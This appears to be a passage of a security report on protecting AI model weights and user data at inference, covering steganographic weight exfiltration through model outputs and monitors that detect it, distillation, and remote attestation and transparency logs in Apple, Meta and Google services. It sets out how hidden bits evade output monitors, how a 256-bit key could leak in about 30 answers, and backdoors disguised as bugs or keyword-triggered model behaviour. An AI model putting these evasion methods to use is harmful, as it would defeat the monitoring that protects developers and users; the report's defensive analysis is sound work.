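A thief who sends weights out through a public service's answers can generally collect only the answers sent to accounts he controls. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens and 4 bytes per token, a terabyte would cost him $2.5 million, which is little compared with the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. But raw weights do not look like ordinary answers, so they would be caught by a filter that searches for long strings of numbers, or by one that measures how improbable a text is according to a language model.

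The thief can avoid such filters with steganography, which hides a message inside innocent-looking content. A language model usually has several plausible next words. If "big" and "large" are about equally likely, code in a compromised engine can pick "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. The thief receives an answer that reads normally and decodes the bits from its word choices.

Rinberg and colleagues propose to catch this by repeating the computation. An engine normally picks each token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, using random numbers generated from a starting number called a seed. If the company fixes the seed in advance, the model, prompt and seed determine every token. A second, trusted server can then check whether the same prompt and seed produce the same tokens. It can check a finished answer in one pass, which typically gives three to ten times the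 throughput of generating the answer token by token.

Even uncompromised servers don't match perfectly. Accelerators round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, and when two tokens are almost tied, the rounding can change which one is chosen. A thief can hide data in these small differences. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that, on the open model Qwen3-30B, their method reduced the hidden information that could get through to less than 0.5% of what it would otherwise be. In their example, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one, by which time the model may have lost much of its value.

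A follow-up, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), found the method harder to use than this suggests. Warr, who works at Anthropic, co-wrote both papers. The follow-up used the 2025 paper's rule for spotting dangerous tokens and raised an alarm the first time one appeared. This missed every attack by a thief who did not know the seed, and raised alarms on nearly all of the honest traffic. It missed the attacks because the rule counted a token as dangerous only if the model also ranked it far down, and the thief was choosing among the top few. The test is somewhat harsh on the 2025 paper, which had not said how to combine evidence over time. The follow-up chose the single-token alarm.

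Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues gather evidence across many answers instead. They first measure how often honest answers contain a mismatch where the two leading tokens were not close to a tie. They then keep a score that starts at 1 and multiply it after each answer by

1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is a cautious estimate of the honest rate, and λ is the size of the bet, fixed before the answer arrives. If q is 10% and the bet is the largest allowed, a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5 and its absence halves it. On honest traffic the multiplier averages at most 1, so the chance that the score ever reaches 200 is at most one in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. The real system averages seven such scores for different definitions of "close", and allows another 0.5% for errors in the estimates.

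In simulations on four open models, this monitor always caught a thief who didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, and never raised a false alarm. It did much worse against a thief who knew the seed and changed only nearly tied tokens. On Qwen3-32B it always caught this thief at about 0.026 bits per token, but on Qwen3-30B it never did within 250 answers, even at 0.030. Code that has taken over the engine can probably see the seed, since the engine needs it to pick tokens, so defenders should plan for a thief who knows it.

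At 0.03 bits per token, even a thief who received all 10 million tokens a second from the table's last row would need about ten months to steal a terabyte of weights, and would pay about $2.7 billion at the assumed price. A 256-bit encryption key, however, would fit into roughly 8,500 tokens, or about 30 answers of the length used in the tests. If the thief already has an encrypted copy of the weights, the key is all he needs. Neither a cap nor an output check reliably protects the key, so the company has to keep it where the engine cannot read it.

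The trusted server also needs its own copy of the weights, which the company must protect at least as well as the first. The monitor's guarantee depends on the prompts, model and serving software staying as they were during calibration, so the company may have to measure honest behaviour again after a new release. Rinberg and colleagues exclude cases where a model reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour, because the trusted server would then produce the same answer.

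### Copying a model by asking it questions

A competitor can copy much of what a model does without access to its servers. In distillation, someone sends a model many prompts, collects the answers and trains another model to give similar ones. In model extraction, the attacker tries to work out the weights, or a close equivalent, from the outputs. Nevo lists both as attacks on AI systems, and the SL5 draft includes a model's outputs among the assets to protect because others could use them for distillation or reverse engineering.

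No measure on the servers prevents a customer from using the answers he buys to copy the model. He needs no login to the servers and no flaw in the engine. Output checking finds nothing wrong, because every token is the one the model should produce with the given seed. A bandwidth cap hardly helps either. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each come to 4 gigabytes, 1/250 the size of the example model's weights, and would take only about nine hours to send even under the 1 Mbit/s cap.

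A copy trained on a model's answers is usually worse than stolen weights. A thief gets the exact model, while a copier has to supply a starting model and the computing power to train it, and may miss abilities that the questions did not bring out. But the copier, like the thief, escapes the original developer's safeguards and monitoring.

To defend against copying through a model's answers, a company can check who its customers are, limit how much each one may ask, withhold the model's thinking tokens, and look for accounts that work through subjects systematically. Limits on each account also slow a thief who hides weights in the model's answers. Someone determined to copy the model will spread the work over many accounts. Some legitimate customers, such as firms that test models, also send long systematic lists of questions, so tighter limits turn away more ordinary business.

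## How a remote party can check what software a server runs

Testing from outside cannot confirm that nobody can log in to a company's servers. A customer who scans the company's public addresses may find no SSH service, but the servers may still accept logins from an internal network. A hidden login function may respond only to one person's key, or exist only on servers that her requests never reach. According to Apple, promises about data logging are similarly hard to check, because researchers usually have no way to confirm that a cloud AI service does not record certain data, and an update could start recording it without anyone outside noticing.

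A remote party can get further by checking what software is present on a node, since that software is a finite set of files. If the company publishes all of the files and shows that its nodes run nothing else, reviewers can search them for a way in. The company's claim then depends on five links, and a gap in any of them may be enough to let an administrator back in.

| Link | How an outsider can check it | What she still has to trust |
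|---|---|---|
| The source code has no login path | Inspection | The reviewers' skill and diligence |
| The published image came from that source code | A reproducible build | The compiler and other build tools |
| This server started that image | Remote attestation | The chip's maker, and the secrecy of the chip's key |
| Nobody can change the software while it runs | Code-signing enforcement inside the attested image | That attackers find no flaw to exploit |
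| Every server that handles requests is of this kind | Client software that refuses unlisted servers | The client software |

### Matching the image to its source code

Reviewers who read the source code look for anything that lets someone choose commands on a live machine, such as consoles, debuggers and services that load new programs. Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp such as summaries of unread messages, gives them relatively little to search. According to Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, revised October 2026), SSH and console access to the protected virtual machines is turned off in production, and operators instead use a diagnostic service with a small set of predictable commands. The service is part of the attested image, so researchers can check which commands it accepts.

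Reviewers can learn what an image does by reading source code only if they know the image was built from that code. Compilers often record the time, the folder names and the order in which they processed the files, so two people who compile the same code usually get different files. For a reproducible build, engineers remove these variations and specify the exact version of every tool and library. Anyone with the source code can then compile it and compare the hash of the result with the hash of the company's image. If the hashes match, the company added nothing during the build.

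Private Processing did not meet this standard when the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed it in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), because outsiders could not rebuild its images from public sources. Meta's own controls also had a gap, because staff had hand-compiled the program that starts the virtual machine. Hess and colleagues warned that changing a single instruction in one program could be enough to add a backdoor. Meta has since automated its builds, which now record where each program came from, and says it is working towards reproducibility.

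Reproducible builds still depend on the compiler. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that added a secret password to Unix's login program even though the source code of both programs looked clean. If every reviewer uses the same compromised compiler, their hashes will match even though the software has been tampered with. Repeating the build with an unrelated compiler can help expose the tampering.

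Reviewers can also examine the image itself instead of the source code. The image contains exactly what the node will load, including anything a malicious compiler added, but machine code takes much longer to understand.

### Measuring, signing and verifying

Remote attestation lets a client check what software a server is running before sending it anything private. Mortensen (2025), in *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, explains that the server provides evidence and the client decides whether that evidence describes an acceptable machine.

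1. When a virtual machine starts, the AMD processor hashes its firmware, kernel, startup files and startup settings. The startup files contain the hash of the rest of the operating system, which in turn checks each application package and adds proof of the check to the evidence.
2. The user's phone connects and sends a random number that it has not used before.
3. The virtual machine creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private, for this connection.
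4. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, its firmware version, and hashes that cover the public key and the phone's random number. The signing key is unique to the chip, and a certificate from AMD vouches for it.
5. The phone checks the signature against AMD's root key, which comes with the WhatsApp app. It also checks the firmware version, the random number, the public key, and a third party's signed proof that the measurement is on the public list of releases.
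6. If everything matches, the phone sends the request over a connection that only this virtual machine can decrypt.

To measure several components, the hardware starts with a fixed value m. For each component c that loads, it replaces m with H(m, H(c)), where H is the hash function. Changing a component, adding one or loading them in a different order gives a different final value, and software that loads later cannot set the value back.

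Leaving out one check can make the others ineffective. Before launch, Meta's attestation reports did not include the phone's random number. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), someone who had stolen the keys of a single connection could therefore have replayed its attestation indefinitely from a fake server anywhere. The phone also took the firmware version from the processor's own report instead of AMD's certificate, so old firmware with known flaws could have passed as new. Meta fixed both problems.

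### Keeping the image unchanged while it runs

After the measurement, code-signing enforcement (the signed list of permitted programs described earlier) prevents anyone from adding a program. The enforcement code is part of the attested image, so a reviewer who has inspected the image knows that the rule applies on every server that attests to that image. Apple relies on this argument when it says that its attestations include all the code on a node. Meta loads each application package once, at startup, and has to reset the virtual machine to change the version.

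Data can change a program's behaviour as much as code can. Hess and colleagues found that Meta's virtual machines accepted a settings file and descriptions of the hardware from the host computer without measuring them. An engineer who controlled the host could have used either one to run her own code inside the virtual machine while the attestation still looked valid. Meta now restricts what the settings may contain and verifies the hardware descriptions at startup. Trail of Bits advises developers to treat everything outside the measurement as potentially hostile.

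Attestation does not reveal an attacker who takes over the inference engine after startup, as at NEAR AI, because the measurement of the files the engine started from stays the same.

### Clients that refuse unlisted servers

A customer cannot inspect a company's whole fleet. If 1% of its servers still accepted logins and she checked 100 connections at random, she would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of those servers. But the connections would not be random if the company recognised her and sent her only to servers that don't accept logins. Client software avoids this problem by checking every connection and refusing to send data to a server that fails the check. The company may still have servers that accept logins, but they receive no requests from this software.

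A request often passes through several servers, and the client may connect to only one of them. In the Meta system that Hess and colleagues reviewed, the phone checked the first server, which checked the servers behind it that ran the models. The phone had to rely on the first server's checks, though the inspected software image showed what those checks were.

To refuse the wrong servers, the client needs to know which images are acceptable. Checking for the company's signature is not enough, because the company could sign a special image for one victim. If a government ordered the company to record a journalist's prompts, the company's engineers could sign an image that saves prompts and route the journalist's requests to a server that runs it. The journalist's client would accept the valid signature, and no other customer would encounter the image.

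Each client requires proof that the image's hash is in a public transparency log, so the engineers have to list the special image where everyone can see it. Researchers who try to download every listed release will find either one that saves prompts or one that the company won't give them. If requests also carry no identifying information, as in Apple's and Meta's designs, the engineers cannot easily send only the journalist's requests to the altered server and would have to send other people's requests there too.

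Many logs use a structure called a Merkle tree. The log's operator hashes each entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. Changing or deleting any entry changes the root. To prove that one entry is among a million, the operator supplies 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The client combines them with the entry's hash and checks that the result is the root. A similar proof shows that today's tree still contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

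The operator could still show the victim one tree and everybody else another. Clients can detect this by comparing roots, or by accepting only roots that independent witnesses have signed after checking that no entries have been removed. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, does this kind of check for WhatsApp's log of users' encryption keys.

A log only records images, so a phone will accept a listed image even if nobody has examined it. In an example that accompanies Mortensen's talk, the client accepts an image only if its hash is both in the log and on a list of reviewed releases. This protects users better, but every security fix then has to wait for review.

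### What Apple publishes and what stays closed

In 2024, Apple promised to log the measurements of all code that runs on its Private Cloud Compute nodes and to publish the software itself, including the operating system and applications, so that outsiders could check it. A user's device encrypts requests only to nodes whose attested measurements match a release in the log. The published images include the unencrypted bootloader and security processor firmware, which Apple had not offered for any earlier platform.

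Researchers can run these images in the Virtual Research Environment, so a researcher who suspects a hidden login service can look for it in nearly the same software that the production nodes run. According to Apple, researchers can also use the environment to list the releases and check that the log is consistent.

Apple has also released the source code of some components under a licence that limits its use. These components include the program that creates a node's attestations and the one on the user's device that checks them. As Mortensen points out, this falls well short of an open system that anyone can rebuild from source. Most researchers therefore have to work from machine code, and they can use only demonstration models.

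Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a software image to publish it, or until relevant software updates are available if that comes sooner. The delay presumably gives Apple time to fix flaws before attackers can study them. However, a malicious image might serve users for almost three months before outsiders could inspect it, although its hash would be public throughout.

Apple makes the hardware whose signatures users have to trust. Trail of Bits' *PCC*, a commentary from the week of the announcement, before Apple had released any code, argued that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. To compensate, Apple inventories each server's components and takes high-resolution images of them before sealing the case. Several Apple teams check the server again at the data centre while an observer from outside the company watches,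 and the server gets the certificate that users' devices require only after this check. Users can't watch these checks themselves, so they have to trust Apple and the observer.

Private Cloud Compute now also runs on Google Cloud, where Apple can use attestations from other companies' chips, which reduces this dependence. Apple says it will publish all the binaries for that version too, and will give researchers access to live nodes in a research mode through its bug bounty programme.

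Outsiders cannot tell from an image or a log entry how many people at Apple have to agree to a release. A company could make its client software require two signatures for each release, but outsiders still could not tell whether two different people hold the keys.

### Google's and Meta's services

Private AI Compute runs Google's Gemini models on the company's own TPU accelerators. Google promises in *Private AI Compute* that nobody has access to users' data, and bases that promise on remote attestation and encryption. It also claims in a technical brief that the trusted nodes run only attested software, that they attest to one another, and that "administrative access into the workloads is not possible". The Hacker News (2025) lists "zero shell access on the TPU platform" among the protections.

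Google's brief links to instructions for a published ledger. The security firm NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days examining parts of the system. Its review covered the hardened TPU platform but left out the phone apps and the part built on AMD's confidential computing. The apps matter because they have to reject a server that fails the checks. Google, like Apple, also designs the accelerators that it vouches for.

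Meta bought its confidential hardware from AMD and NVIDIA, so it cannot vouch for the chips itself. It also has an outside company, Cloudflare, keep its log, which Meta acknowledges is a simple log rather than a Merkle tree. Cloudflare signs each entry with a time and a sequence number, and phones check the signature. A phone has no mathematical proof that its entry is in the same log that researchers see, so it relies on Cloudflare not to sign an entry and then hide it. Hess and colleagues listed this reliance on a single honest party among their findings.

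They also found that the phone did not check which log a proof came from. Meta had several logs, including test logs that nobody monitored, so an engineer could have listed a malicious image in a test log. Meta fixed this by naming the expected log in the app.

Another problem is that an old image with a known flaw still has a genuine log entry. Meta handles this by having operating system images expire after weeks and models after months. It also publishes a list of withdrawn releases every three hours, and each signature on that list expires after a day.

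Meta gives its software images to "eligible researchers", whereas Apple offers its own to the public. Meta keeps its models and system prompts (the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message) private and logs only their hashes. According to CyberInsider, NCC Group also reviewed Meta's service and considered its transparency incomplete, partly because Meta had not open-sourced all the programs.

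### A login path disguised as a mistake

An engineer who wanted a way into a locked node would add something that looks like an ordinary bug to a public image, rather than an SSH server. Hess and colleagues described a version of the program that starts the virtual machine in which only the first four bytes of a startup file's 32-byte hash are compared. This version passes every ordinary test. Finding an altered startup file that matches four bytes takes about four billion attempts, which is easy for a computer, while matching all 32 bytes is infeasible. The altered file could then give the engineer root access to a server whose attestation looked correct.

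Hess and colleagues judged Meta's system, which did not aim to keep out all malicious code, by a standard of "eventual transparency", under which such code may be present as long as somebody is likely to find it eventually. They concluded that the system they first reviewed did not meet this standard, because one engineer could have hidden code that outsiders and even Meta's own security staff would very probably never find.

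More reviewers help, but if each has a one in ten chance of noticing a particular flaw, ten working independently will still all miss it about a third of the time. Meta releases a new operating system image roughly every week, so reviewers have to repeat the work about 50 times a year. With readable source code and a reproducible build, they need to examine only the lines that changed. Without these, they have to examine machine code, much of which can change after a small edit to the source.

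If someone finds the flaw, the log shows which releases contained it and when the company published them. That may deter an engineer who expects to stay at the company from adding a flaw deliberately, though she can always say it was a mistake.

### A forged or stolen hardware key

An attacker who uses the physical attacks described earlier to extract the key from one genuine processor can sign a report for a machine running any software. The transparency log would not expose him, because his report would give the public hash of a genuine image.

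As with key servers, the remedy is to accept only listed machines. Meta's phones at first accepted any genuine AMD processor that reported the right image, wherever it was. Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised hosts in an external log, so auditors can check whether the list includes a chip whose key has leaked. The list does not help if an attacker secretly extracts the key of a machine on it, so Hess and colleagues also recommended records of who has had custody of each processor.

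The chip's manufacturer is harder to guard against. InfoQ (2025) cites a commenter who said that the maker holds the keys and might share access, willingly or under compulsion. Meta treats collusion with its hardware vendors as out of scope. A company can require attestations from two vendors, as Apple does on Google Cloud, so that one dishonest manufacturer can't defeat the check alone.

### Parts outside the measured boundary

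An attestation covers only the virtual machine or node that produced it, so it does not cover, for example, a gateway that decrypts prompts before they reach it.

Private Processing keeps requests encrypted until they reach the protected machine, but a server that passes every check still sends some data out by design. If a request needs current information, the model writes a search query and sends it unencrypted to other Meta systems, which pass it to a search engine. Meta limits this to five queries of at most 100 characters per prompt, does not attach the user's identity, and lets the user see the queries or turn searching off. But a query about a rare illness may be private even without a name.

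Meta also monitors SSH logins on the host computers that run the protected virtual machines, which suggests that staff can still log in to those hosts. They cannot log in to the virtual machines, which read the messages, and Meta promises that they cannot see inside them either. That promise depends on AMD's processor.

### Companies that cannot publish their code or weights

Many AI developers treat their inference engines as trade secrets, and those that sell access to closed models do not publish the weights, but they can still publish hashes. If every client checks the same logged hash of the weights, the company cannot secretly give one user a different model, even though nobody outside the company knows what is in the file.

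Hashes do not show that a file is harmless. Hess and colleagues imagined a model that Meta's engineers had trained to give much longer answers whenever a message contained certain keywords. Someone watching the encrypted traffic could recognise those messages by the length of the answers. Meta agreed that this could leak a little information about unidentified users, but considered the impact low and has not fully prevented it. Hess and colleagues also found that Meta's hashes for private files covered the contents but not the file names, so someone could swap the roles of two files without changing the hash. Meta replied that these files cannot contain code that the system would run, and postponed a fix.

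A company that must keep its engine secret can publish everything around it, including the operating system, the rules that confine the engine, and the only channels through which data enters and leaves. Reviewers could then confirm that nobody can log in to the operating system and that the engine cannot open its own connections. They could not rule out that the engine treats a secret phrase in a prompt as a command and returns the result in its answer. To check for that, they would need the engine's code, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement, and the public would then have to trust them. Meta already lets outside reviewers see its private models and prompts on these terms.

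### Why weights need a different proof

All of these methods work better for users' data than for a model's weights, because a user holds her data until she chooses to send it. Her device can first demand evidence of what software the server runs, and withhold the data if that evidence is missing. If the checks work, her prompt is readable only on servers that passed them.

Suppose the developer, which already has the weights, runs the same model on 1,000 locked nodes for customers and 100 ordinary servers for research. Every customer's device connects to a locked node and every check succeeds, while researchers log in to the other servers and can copy the weights. The attestations are accurate, but they don't cover the research servers, because no customer's data goes there.

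A developer could offer more evidence by attesting the key server that releases the weights' decryption key. Outsiders could inspect the key server's image and its list of approved software, and a log could record every change to that list. Outsiders would then see if the developer approved an image with a shell. This would show where the key goes, provided that the key has never existed anywhere else.

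Remote attestation doesn't show that the developer destroyed the unencrypted copy of the weights left over from training, so an outsider who wants proof of the deletion must still confirm that no copy exists. The developer could avoid this problem only by training the model on attested machines that encrypt the weights before saving them. Researchers would then have to do all their later work on the weights inside such machines too.

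### What users, customers and regulators can learn

An ordinary user learns only that her app found nothing wrong. The app usually comes from the company she is trying to check, though researchers can examine it because anyone can download it. WhatsApp users can also turn on reports that record what the app sent to Private Processing, along with the attestation, AMD's certificates and Cloudflare's signature. A user can export her report and ask an expert to verify it, but it covers only her own requests.

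A business customer can run its own client software, perhaps based on an open framework such as OpenPCC, and decide which software images to accept. It can refuse each new release until its own staff or a reviewer has examined it, and it may be able to negotiate access to code that the public cannot see. But it may lose some of the protection of anonymity. Mortensen points out that a service has to link requests to a customer to charge for them, and an anonymous system avoids that link. If the provider knows which requests come from a law firm, it can send them all to one server, so the firm has more reason to check every connection.

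A regulator with legal powers can demand evidence that client software cannot collect, including the list of people who may sign releases, the records of who approved each release, and an inventory of the company's accelerators to compare with the list of attested machines. If the company owns 10,000 accelerators and only 8,000 are in attested nodes, the regulator can ask what the other 2,000 are running and who can log in to them. This comparison would not reveal a copy of the weights on a storage server or a researcher's disk.
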